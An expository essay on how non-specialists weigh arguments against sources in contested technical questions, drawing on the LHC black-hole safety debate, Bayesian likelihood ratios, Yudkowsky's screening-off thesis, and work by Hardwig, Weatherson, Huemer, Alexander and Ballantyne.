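# Judging Arguments and Judging Sources on Contested Technical Questions

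## What is the difference between judging an argument and judging its source?

When specialists disagree about a technical question, a non-specialist who needs an answer can judge the arguments by studying how the thing works, what the measurements show, and whether each step follows from the one before. They can also judge the sources by studying the people who make the claim and the history of similar claims. Philosophers discuss this choice as part of the study of testimony and expertise, and courts face it whenever two expert witnesses contradict each other. Almost everyone uses both methods, often in a single conversation, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

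### One safety report and two readers

In 2008 CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, which would collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that the collisions would make microscopic black holes that would settle in the Earth and grow. Walter Wagner, whom Physics World described as a trained nuclear physicist, and his colleague Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to prevent the start. CERN's management asked five physicists to re-examine the question, and their paper, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat.

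Suppose two people read that review. One works through the physics. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth for as long as it has existed, and a cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts or more releases at least as much energy on impact as a collision in the machine. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such particles reach each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the planet's whole surface (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and age (4.5 billion years), that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The Earth has survived all of them, and they number roughly a hundred thousand times what the collider's two main detectors would see over their planned lifetime.

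The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, which Ellis and colleagues address openly. Anything a cosmic ray produces keeps moving at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a collider drives two beams into each other head-on and can leave its products moving slowly. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth either way, but a neutral one might not. For that case, Ellis and colleagues turn to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole and which astronomers still observe.

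The other reader skips the physics and asks who wrote the review, who disagrees with it and how earlier assurances turned out. Johnson (2009), a law professor, asked these questions in *The Black Hole Case* on behalf of judges, who might have to rule on the collider without being able to follow the science. He compared the review's five authors to five employees of a drug company vouching for the company's drug. The comparison is slightly unfair, because only four of them give CERN as their address on the title page, while the fifth, Igor Tkachev, gives an institute in Moscow. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga had written a paper questioning the black-hole analysis. Five physicists from the Scientific Policy Committee, which is also part of CERN, fully endorsed the review in their *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* and added that most experts thought the black-hole scenario impossible.

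The history looks worse, because the argument for safety kept changing. By Johnson's account, the argument in 1999 was that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001, theorists working with extra dimensions of space had shown that CERN's collider might. In 2003 the argument was that any such black hole would evaporate through Hawking radiation. A year later William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation, called that into question, and by 2008 CERN's case for safety no longer depended on it. Johnson takes these changes as a reason to doubt the newest argument too. They are some reason to doubt it, but the conclusion that the collider is safe stayed the same each time, and nobody has shown it to be false.

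The reader who multiplies fluxes by areas is doing **object-level analysis**, which means reasoning about a claim from how the system it concerns works and the evidence about that system. The reader who looks up affiliations is doing **source-based reasoning**, which relies on who asserts or denies the claim and how such people or claims have fared before. Source-based reasoning often ends in **deference**, which means adopting another person's view, or moving towards it, because they hold it. It can also move the reader away from a view when its source has a poor history or a strong motive.

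### Three kinds of evidence about sources

People run several things together when they reason about sources, and it helps to pull them apart.

The simplest evidence is the spread of opinion among people who have studied the question. Their opinions carry weight because they have presumably seen things the reader has not, but how much weight depends on how many of them studied it independently. On neutral, stable black holes, both the safety review and the committee's endorsement rely on a single paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, and Mangano also co-wrote the review. A reader who counts three documents in favour has found one detailed analysis and two groups of physicists who accept it.

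A speaker's interests bear on whether they would have said the same thing had it been false. Johnson argues that a particle physicist who spoke against the collider would have risked tenure, publication and the goodwill of colleagues, so the profession's silence is weaker evidence than it seems. A **track record** is how a person's or group's earlier checkable claims turned out. Citing a book by the physicist Leonard Susskind, Johnson reports that Giddings held on to a mistaken idea about Hawking radiation in the 1990s. This is thin evidence because a track record needs successes as well as failures, and Johnson gives no count of either.

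Finally, a judge can ask how often claims of this type have proved false, whoever makes them. The set of past cases that a person treats as similar to the present one is the **reference class**, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the **base rate**. The base rate depends on which class the judge chooses. In Johnson's history, physicists stopped relying on two of the three black-hole arguments within a decade. He also considers scientific papers in general, for which he cites a retraction rate below one in ten thousand. Neither class is obviously the right one. Johnson advises judges to ask how new a theory is and how many assumptions an argument needs, which teaches them about arguments of that kind rather than about black holes. These questions matter because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable*, the probability in a safety report holds only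 if the report's argument is sound.

### Why nobody can check everything

Even a reader who works through the physics relies on other people's detectors for the cosmic-ray flux. The argument from white dwarfs also needs the mass, age and magnetic field of eight stars, and for five of them, as Johnson points out, Giddings and Mangano cite a single observational paper from 2007. Checking the reasoning does not verify those measurements. Object-level analysis of any modern technical question reaches a point where the reader takes somebody's word.

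In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that depending on others for what we believe is both unavoidable and rational. He begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Life is short, much of the evidence makes sense only after long training, and he suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to understand some of it, such as the evidence for relativity.

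Hardwig then asks what entitles a layperson, B, to believe something on the word of an expert, A. He answers that B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. B needs grounds for thinking that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, and this can be enough even if B could never do the inquiry, cannot judge the results and does not understand them. Hardwig observes that anyone who denies this has to accept the strange consequence that people's beliefs become less rational as their society learns more, because each person can verify a smaller share of what bears on those beliefs.

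Hardwig concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they acknowledge as an expert. The natural objection is that a responsible person should think for themselves, or at least check up on the experts. Hardwig grants that people can avoid relying on some experts by choosing where to invest the effort, but anyone who tried to do so everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Checking up on a doctor mostly means asking other doctors, which makes the chain of trust longer without removing it.

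That conclusion is strong, and it fits best where the experts are easy to identify and agree. On a contested question, people have to decide which expert to believe, which Hardwig calls a logically later problem. He mentions the patient who has received conflicting medical opinions only in a footnote, and says merely that the patient should not make his own diagnosis.

### The inside view and the outside view

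A better-known distinction, from the psychology of forecasting, is easily confused with this one. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. A forecaster who works from the plan and its details takes the **inside view**. Taking the **outside view** means setting most of those details aside and looking at how a class of similar cases went. In an example from *Inside Outside View*, an entry on the reasoning discussion site LessWrong, a person who can do a fifth of a project each day expects to finish in five days. If they instead recall that they finished all their earlier projects just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, they expect to need thirty days.

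The contrast between inside and outside views concerns how someone uses past cases, while the contrast between object-level and source-based reasoning concerns what the evidence is about. The two contrasts are independent. The cosmic-ray argument is object-level because it deals with particles and planets, not anyone's opinion. Yet it is also close to a pure outside view, because it relies on a very large class of past collisions, none of them followed by disaster. (The worry about slow-moving black holes is then that the class does not match the case.) Conversely, someone who suspects that a particular author softened a conclusion to protect a job is reasoning about a source from the details of a single case.

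The terms have also spread well beyond their first meaning. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, drew up lists of what he had heard people describe by each name, mostly in conversations about when advanced AI would arrive. Under "outside view" he had:

- forecasting from a reference class, and extending a trend;
- averaging several methods by intuition;
- correcting for a suspected bias;
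- deferring to the many, such as markets or expert surveys;
- distrusting a claim because it sounds weird;
- a starting probability, wherever it came from.

His "inside view" list contained detailed causal models, models of any sort, intuitions from imagining a scenario in detail, subject expertise, deference to a trusted few, and trend extrapolation again, if it came with an argument for choosing that trend. A forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appeared on both lists.

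Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, recommends dropping the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and naming the specific method instead. A listener who hears that something is unlikely "on the outside view" cannot tell whether the speaker has a dataset or a feeling that the idea is odd. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of the uses involve a reference class. His more serious complaint is that forecasting from reference classes has earned a good reputation, and people trust the other methods more because they share its name. He still thinks each method is useful in some situations.

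One commenter on Kokotajlo's post defends the grouping, arguing that most of the first list involves looking for patterns and reasoning statistically, while most of the second involves looking at mechanisms and reasoning causally. The commenter adds that keeping track of which is going on helps people see what an argument is trying to do, and need not imply that either is better. This seems right but incomplete. Even deference is partly statistical, since it rests on how often people of that sort turn out to be correct. But the grouping puts deference to a few trusted people with causal models and deference to a large crowd with trend lines, which separates two kinds of deference that fail for similar reasons. Kokotajlo's narrower names are more useful for deciding what to believe when experts disagree.

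### Putting both on one scale

Evidence about a system and evidence about a source can both change the probability of the same claim, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of one in five is odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E,

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

or, in words, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the **likelihood ratio**. That ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

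Suppose a laboratory announces that a cheap additive doubles the life of a battery, and one in five such announcements has held up in the past. The starting odds that the claim is true are then 1 to 4. A battery chemist now endorses the claim. This chemist has endorsed 90 per cent of past announcements that held up and 30 per cent of those that failed, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. Counting announcements gives the same result. Out of 100, the chemist endorses 18 of the 20 true ones and 24 of the 80 false ones, so 18 of the 42 endorsed announcements are true.

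In this calculation, the base rate for claims of this type sets the starting odds. The chemist's opinion is the new evidence, and the chemist's track record and interests determine its likelihood ratio. If the chemist owned shares in the laboratory and would have endorsed the additive whether or not it worked, the two percentages would be equal and the ratio would be 1. The endorsement would then leave the odds unchanged, although the chemist might still be right.

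Hardwig held that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for the claim itself, because learning that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim. Almassi rejects this "no-evidence thesis" in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. In Bayesian terms Almassi has the better argument, since the endorsement in the calculation above raised the reader's probability from 20 to 43 per cent. Hardwig is still right that B's reasons depend on A's, because the endorsement is evidence only because the chemist has at some point studied batteries.

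Suppose the reader then examines the laboratory's test data and judges them four times as probable if the additive works as they would be if it did not. The odds that it works rise from 3:4 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. This second multiplication is valid only if the chemist's endorsement did not rest on those data; otherwise the reader has counted the same tests twice.

The reader now has two numbers. Without the chemist, the base rate and the data give 50 per cent. This is the reader's **independent impression**, what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, before allowing for what others believe. The 75 per cent is the **all-things-considered view**, which also allows for what others believe. According to *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, people sometimes use "inside view" and "outside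 view" for this contrast too, which is one more reason to keep separate names. It matters which number the reader passes on, because a friend who hears "75 per cent", then asks the chemist and multiplies the odds by 3, counts the chemist twice, while a friend who starts from 50 per cent does not.

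## Once you have the argument, does it matter who made it?

In the battery example, the reader could count both the chemist's endorsement and the laboratory's test data because the endorsement did not rest on those data. Suppose instead that the chemist had endorsed the additive after reading only those tests. A reader who works through the same tests with equal skill then has everything the chemist had, and the endorsement seems to add nothing.

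Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, turned this thought into a general thesis in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He uses "authority" to mean the standing of a trusted expert, not the power to give orders.

### Yudkowsky's thesis

The essay begins with Barry, a famous geologist, making a surprising claim about rocks to a listener called Arthur. Barry gives no reasons, and Arthur thinks the claim is 90 per cent likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, makes an equally surprising claim, and Arthur gives it 10 per cent. In a second case, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's explanation needs several leaps of faith. Arthur again gives the first claim 90 per cent and the second 10 per cent.

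So far a good source and a good argument seem to be worth the same. Arthur then asks each speaker for whatever he has not yet heard. Barry and Charles give full technical arguments of equal quality, and their references check out. David and Ernie turn out to have similar credentials, whether strong or weak. Yudkowsky argues that Arthur should still find David much more credible than Ernie, but Barry at most slightly more credible than Charles. Once people know the whole argument, they have little left to learn from the source, though they would still want to hear the argument if they knew only the source.

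This conclusion depends on three premises that Yudkowsky states. Arthur must understand the technical argument, since otherwise he is back to judging the speaker. He must also have the whole argument, including every step the speaker took and every authority the speaker relied on. Finally, a claim's truth must make good arguments for it more likely, and experts must come to believe the claim because they meet those arguments.

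The causal order is what produces **screening off**. One fact screens off another when, for a person who knows the first, the second adds no information about the claim. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives a definition that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. C screens off B from A if

P(A | B) > P(A), and P(A | B and C) = P(A | C).

In words, B raises the probability of A when taken alone, but makes no difference to anyone who already knows C. Yudkowsky's illustration is a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90 per cent of the time it is on. A person who knows only that it is night should give a slippery pavement 9 per cent. A person who knows that the sprinkler is running should give it 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. For arguments and experts, the corresponding claim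 is

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument).

### Does he show it or assume it?

In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, one reader liked the conclusion but complained that nothing in the essay supports it, because the scenarios only state what Yudkowsky believes. The reader said that rearranging a few words would make an equally plausible case that authority screens off evidence, a view the reader attributed to medieval scholars, for whom authority decided what counted as evidence. Yudkowsky assumes that experts base their beliefs on evidence, which is close to what he wanted to prove. Another commenter replied that experts often change their beliefs because of evidence, but nobody sees evidence change because of what experts believe.

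The complaint about the scenarios is fair, but the asymmetry does follow once the causal order is granted, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. A strong argument for it exists 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. An expert accepts the claim 90 per cent of the time when there is a strong argument and 30 per cent of the time when there is none. Hearing only that the expert accepts the claim raises its probability from 50 to 65 per cent. Finding the strong argument raises it to 80 per cent, where it stays whether or not the expert agrees. The expert's acceptance does not screen off the argument in the same way. A reader who already knows that the expert accepts the claim should still move to 80 per cent on finding a strong argument, and to 20 per cent on learning that there is none.

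The commenter's answer supports the causal order, although "never" is too strong, because experts' beliefs influence which experiments people run. It also leaves a gap, because screening off requires that the truth reach the expert only through the argument that the reader has. Another commenter noticed that Yudkowsky uses one name for both the argument that convinced the expert and the argument the expert gives to others, which always differ a little. One of the earliest commenters thought the difference was much larger, since what people present, even to well-informed audiences, is often a small fraction of what persuaded them.

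Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of any counter-evidence, and that judging a single step of an argument may take intuition built on thirty years' experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he considers this advantage small and easy to outweigh, and mentions that he has a minor correction to one of Jaynes's books.

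### How much checking removes

Nobody understands an argument either perfectly or not at all, so it helps to see what partial understanding does. Suppose that 5 per cent of specialists' arguments on some subject contain a flaw, against 50 per cent of amateurs'. A reader checks an argument, catches a certain share of the flaws, and never objects to a sound argument. If f is the share of arguments with a flaw and d the share of flaws that the reader catches, then

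P(flaw | none found) = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)].

Suppose a reader catches 60 per cent of flaws. Out of 1,000 amateur arguments, 500 have a flaw and the reader misses 200 of them. With the 500 sound arguments, 700 pass, of which 29 per cent have a flaw. Out of 1,000 specialist arguments, 50 have a flaw and the reader misses 20 of them, so 970 pass, of which about 2 per cent have a flaw.

| Share of flaws the reader catches | Chance of a flaw, specialist | Chance of a flaw, amateur |
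|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| 60% | about 2% | about 29% |
| 99% | about 0.05% | about 1% |

As the reader checks the arguments, the gap between the specialist's and the amateur's probability of a flaw falls from 45 percentage points to 27, and then to less than one. For most purposes, a careful reader can then forget who wrote the argument. But the odds of a flaw are still nineteen times as high for the amateur's argument as for the specialist's, just as they were before any checking, because checking multiplies both odds by the same factor. This hardly matters to someone choosing a battery, but it matters a good deal where a single undetected error could be a disaster, as with the safety review of the Large Hadron Collider.

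The assumption that the reader never objects to a sound argument is generous. Suppose the reader who catches 60 per cent of flaws also sees a flaw in 10 per cent of sound arguments. An apparent flaw in an amateur's argument is then real 86 per cent of the time. In a specialist's argument it is real only 24 per cent of the time, so a reader who seems to have refuted a specialist has more probably misread something. The source therefore matters most when the reader's check and the source's standing conflict. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes a high-school student who goes through a proof line by line and finds nothing wrong, after which a mathematician glances at it and calls it invalid. Few people would side with the student. (How many flaws laypeople catch in practice is an empirical question.)

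### What checking cannot reach

Some of an expert's evidence is never written down. Another commenter points out that mathematicians can be quite sure of a statement long before they can sketch a proof, and that an outsider would have to do much of the same mathematics to understand why. Someone replies that mathematics is a poor example, because non-experts can verify a finished proof fairly easily. Each is right about a different stage of the work. The mathematician's confidence is evidence before there is a proof, when no published argument exists that could screen it off, but a competent checker needs it much less once there is one. Disputes among specialists outside mathematics tend to resemble the earlier stage, since there is never a finished proof.

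Selection is harder to notice, because every line of a selected argument can be sound. In the battery additive example, the test data were four times as probable if the additive worked as if it did not. Suppose a single test comes out well 80 per cent of the time if the additive works and 20 per cent of the time if it does not. One laboratory ran one test and would have published any result. Another ran five independent tests and published one good result, as it would have done whenever it had at least one. The two reports may be identical word for word, and even a careful reader will find no mistake in either. But five tests produce at least one good result 99.97 per cent of the time if the additive works and 67 per cent of the time if it does not, so the likelihood ratio for the second laboratory's report is about 1.5 instead of 4. With a base rate of one in five, the probability that the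 additive works is 50 per cent given the first laboratory's report and only 27 per cent given the second's.

Here the reader needs to know how the source chooses what to publish. A reader who had all five results would not need to know this. One good result and four bad ones would be 64 times as probable if the additive did not work as if it did. Arguments raise the same problem, though what is left out is harder to count. An advocate can give ten sound considerations for one side and omit the two best ones against it, and a reader who does not know the subject cannot tell that they are missing.

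The last gap is data that the reader has to take on trust. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to include it in Bayes' rule. What the reader has is a report of evidence, and the probability of receiving that report depends both on the claim H and on whether the source is reliable:

P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable).

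The same formula with "not H" in place of H gives the other half of the likelihood ratio. The source's reliability limits how much the reader can learn from its report. Suppose the reader starts out 50 per cent confident in the claim, the source has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source sends a favourable report half the time whatever the truth. If the reader fully trusted the source, a report of evidence favouring the claim by 99 to 1 would raise their confidence to 99 per cent. From this source, the same report raises it to 79 per cent, and a report of conclusive evidence would raise it only to 80. Stronger claims from the same source would then add almost nothing, but it would help a great deal if somebody else repeated the measurements.

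### How people combine source and content

Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people weigh sources in roughly this way. In one experiment, 97 pupils in their last years of school in South Wales read short dialogues and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. Depending on the version, there had been fifty experiments or one, and Dave had read about them in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews". The other dialogues were about a genetically modified crop, the release date of a games console and whether a shop had a certain dress, and each pupil saw all four combinations of source and evidence, each on a different topic.

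A more reliable source and more evidence both raised the ratings, and the source had the larger effect. The F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the scatter within them and stays near 1 when a factor has no effect, was 247.72 for the source and 101.71 for the amount of evidence. Strong evidence from a reliable source also earned higher ratings than the two effects added together would predict (interaction F = 7.91).

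The other experiment measured people's own beliefs. Hahn and colleagues asked 120 students at Cardiff University, twenty in each of six conditions, how far they believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would raise their energy levels, before and after a message about it. The message came from an independent consumer watchdog or the same dubious email address. The strong version cited tests in which athletes ran 200 metres 6 per cent faster, a weaker version quoted enthusiastic sportspeople, and a very weak one praised the bubbles and the name. With the weaker message, the watchdog changed people's beliefs significantly more than the email did (F = 12.36). The difference between the sources was not significant with the strong message (F = 1.87) or the very weak one (F = 3.44).

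Two of the printed figures for this experiment look wrong. Hahn and colleagues give 16.16 for the interaction and 25.53 for the effect of evidence, but if the groups were equal in size, their other figures imply about 6.2 and 10.9. Both results would still be significant, so the conclusion still holds.

The result for the strong message does not show screening off, where good evidence makes the source irrelevant. The students could not check the athletes' times, so an anonymous email should have left them with more doubt than a watchdog did. With twenty people in a group, the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference. The Bayesian model is hard to refute with this design, because it lets the advantage of a reliable source grow or shrink as the evidence gets stronger, depending on how convinced people already are. The experiments do establish that ordinary readers use both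 the evidence and its source, and do not just add the two up.

### When criticism of a source is a fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against judging a claim by its source. An **ad hominem** argument attacks the speaker instead of what the speaker said. The **genetic fallacy** is the mistake of confusing where a belief came from with whether it is justified. Erol, in *Genetic Fallacy and Its Application to an Anti-Immigrant Argument*, tentatively credits the name to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. A standard example, used in Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, is the chemist August Kekulé, who claimed to have discovered the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure, because the idea had to be judged by chemical tests.

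Still, the origin of a belief can matter. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks what could make a belief trustworthy other than a reliable process behind it. People trust a move by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand how its program searches, although they cannot search the possible games themselves. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement describes arguments that infer that a belief is probably true from the best explanation of why it exists. If forty ships' logs mention a reef, the best explanation may well be that the reef is there. A critic can reasonably reply that thirty-nine of the captains copied the same old chart, even though this reply concerns only the origin of the belief.

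Screening off helps to tell good criticism of a source from bad. Such criticism is evidence to the extent that the listener still relies on the source for something. Johnson's complaint that CERN's physicists had judged their own employer's machine bears on whether they would have left out an awkward possibility or been too generous with uncertain data. It has no bearing on the multiplication of the cosmic-ray flux by the Earth's surface area, which anyone can repeat. A critic commits the fallacy by answering the multiplication with a remark about the employer, but not by asking what else the physicists considered.

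People also misjudge how much such criticism should change their minds. Discrediting a source usually only removes the support it gave, as with the chemist who owned shares in the laboratory. A source's assertion counts against a claim only if the source is more likely to make it when the claim is false, as with the habitual liar whom Hahn and colleagues mention. A motive seldom shows this, because someone who is paid to defend a product will defend it whether it is good or bad.

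### Can a judgement screen off the evidence behind it?

Weatherson asks the reverse question, whether the evidence still matters once someone has made a judgment based on it. Suppose someone examines evidence E and concludes that p is true. Call the fact that she reached this conclusion J. If she is rational, J is some evidence for p, for her as well as for a stranger who hears about it. But she reached the conclusion because of E, so counting both E and J double-counts the evidence. One remedy is to say that E screens off J, which is Yudkowsky's thesis applied to a person's own beliefs. The other is to say that J screens off E, a principle Weatherson calls "Judgments Screen Evidence" and rejects.

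The principle that judgements screen evidence is less strange than it sounds. Detectives use fingerprints to establish that a suspect was at the scene, and once they know he was there, the prints add nothing. Perhaps evidence likewise matters only for the judgement it leads to. Weatherson thinks several philosophers need a principle like this. David Christensen, for example, imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often in the past. One gets $42 and the other $45. Christensen holds that each should give the two answers about equal credence. This follows easily if judgements screen evidence, because all that remains is two conflicting judgements from equally reliable people. Weatherson replies that the arithmetic is still available as evidence. If the bill was $70, half is $35, a 20 per cent tip adds $7, and the share is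 $42.

Weatherson's main objection is a regress. If a person's judgement J replaces her evidence E, she must now judge on the basis of J. That produces a new judgement, which should replace J in turn, and so on until she has no evidence left. A defender could reply that a rational judgement is one she would still endorse after learning that she had made it, so all the later judgements agree with the first. Weatherson's counterexample is a baseball forecaster who knows that he is slightly overconfident. Whenever his credence is x, the right credence is x + sin(2πx)/50. If he is at 75 per cent, he should be at 73, then at 71, and so on down to 50. Only credences of 0, 50 and 100 per cent need no correction, so the defender's reply would make these his only rational options. Yet he can surely be reasonable in thinking that a strong home team will probably, but not certainly, win.

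Weatherson is less persuasive about a tired doctor, another of Christensen's cases. The doctor has prescribed a treatment when a nurse tells her she has been awake for 36 hours. Christensen says she should become less confident in her diagnosis. Weatherson replies that she should double-check because doctors owe their patients special care, and that she may still be right to believe the diagnosis. But if there were no patient and she were only betting on the diagnosis as an exercise, she would surely want better odds after hearing from the nurse. News about her own reliability seems to affect how confident she should be, even if the symptoms are still evidence.

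Philosophers call such news higher-order evidence, but disagree about how to handle it. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, Bradley (2025) finds it highly plausible that people should lose confidence when they learn that their reasoning went wrong, but acknowledges that attempts to say exactly how have run into problems. In *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue that almost all evidence is partly higher-order. If so, nobody can neatly separate facts about the world from facts about how well someone has reasoned from them.

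Weatherson's objections concern a person's own judgement. An outside expert's judgement is a different case, because a layperson who looks at the expert's evidence may read it poorly. A patient who looks at an X-ray after the radiologist has described it learns almost nothing more from the image, so the radiologist's judgement does screen off the evidence for the patient. A second radiologist who has studied the same image closely is in Arthur's position and has little to learn from the first one's opinion. Someone with moderate skill, such as a nurse who has seen many X-rays, learns something from both the image and the radiologist's opinion. But the nurse's and radiologist's readings are worth less together than if they came from separate images, because anything misleading in the image can mislead them both.

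## Can a non-specialist judge the arguments?

A reader can ignore who made an argument only if they would notice when the argument was wrong. A patient looking at an X-ray would notice almost none of a radiologist's mistakes, and on most contested technical questions, most people are closer to the patient than to a second radiologist. Three authors have concluded, for different reasons, that people in this position should trust their own assessment of arguments much less than they usually do.

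### Huemer's case for trusting the experts

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2005) considers a person who wants a true belief about a public controversy such as gun control, but would rather have no belief than a false one. This person is not exceptionally clever and has no important evidence that most experts lack. They can adopt the view of most experts (Credulity), give up on finding an answer (Skepticism), or weigh the evidence and arguments themselves, giving no weight to the fact that an expert accepts them (Critical Thinking). Textbooks recommend Critical Thinking, but Huemer points out that few people would recommend it to a friend with chronic abdominal pain.

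Huemer compares people to measuring devices. Anyone would choose a device that is right 80 per cent of the time over one that is right 60 per cent of the time. He argues that experts are the better device because they are intelligent and well informed and have spent longer on the question. If the experts agree, a layperson who thinks the question through may reach the same conclusion and gain nothing, reach a different one and probably be wrong, or reach none and probably miss the truth. If the experts disagree, Huemer infers that they are unreliable on this question and that a layperson is unlikely to do better, so the layperson should suspend judgement.

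Huemer also imagines a sincere student who passes a course in critical thinking, studies the foundations of ethics, and reports that one theory, non-cognitivism, is correct. Few professors would adopt the theory on the student's word. But if the student's methods are too unreliable to convince a professor who knows he used them, it is hard to see why the student should be convinced.

An obvious reply is to use both devices. Huemer answers that a layperson's impression deserves less weight than a typical expert's, so it hardly matters once the layperson has counted all the experts, and that people tend to overrate their own impressions. The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the two devices make their errors independently. If both indicate that the claim is true, its probability is 86 per cent. If only the better device does, its probability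 is 73 per cent. The worse device never reverses the verdict, so it is useful for deciding how much to stake on an answer but not for picking one. The gain is smaller in practice, because a layperson who learned the subject from the experts' books will share some of their errors.

Huemer's argument is weakest where experts disagree. If half of them say yes and half say no, then half of them are wrong, but a layperson need not do equally badly. The experts may be divided by something that does not affect the layperson, such as a professional interest or loyalty to a school of thought. Huemer accepts this. He thinks Critical Thinking is probably a layperson's best bet when the experts have generally not tried to reason carefully, or when something about them makes them worse at it than ordinary people. He adds that the mere possibility of bias is not enough, since laypeople are biased too.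 His advice on a contested question therefore depends on why the experts disagree, which is hard to discover without examining either their arguments or the experts themselves. (The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that laypeople can do the latter.)

### When every argument is convincing

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, when he was young. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth when he read other fringe authors, who also seemed to have proved their theories even though the theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood, for example, cannot be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible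 about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. He uses the term **epistemic learned helplessness** for giving up on judging arguments in a field where you know you cannot tell good ones from bad.

Alexander uses Bayes' rule to justify not being moved by convincing arguments. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. The inference is valid, but the premise is a matter of degree. Suppose a reader finds 90 per cent of the arguments for true claims convincing, and 60 per cent of the arguments for false ones. The ratio is then 1.5, so a convincing argument should raise the probability of a claim from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. This reader is far too gullible to trust every convincing argument, but would lose some information by ignoring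 arguments altogether. Alexander also goes further than his premise allows when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right. The premise only justifies keeping the probability he started with, which need not be zero.

His experience suggests a test that anyone can repeat, which is to read the best cases for five incompatible theories. A person who finds all five convincing has been wrong at least four times, and so has reason to be cautious about trusting their reaction to a sixth.

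Alexander acknowledges that this attitude protects whatever a person already believes, including a belief in astrology in circles where the claim that astrology does not work sounds weird. He still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but not when judging carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad that some people never learn to be helpless, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is false.

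### Experts outside their field

Intelligence and training do not solve the problem. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of an **epistemic trespasser**, someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack competence.

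Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. To explain the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers confidently may be trespassing on the other fields without noticing. Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they lack relevant evidence or skills from another field should become less confident, unless they have good reason to think the gap does not matter.

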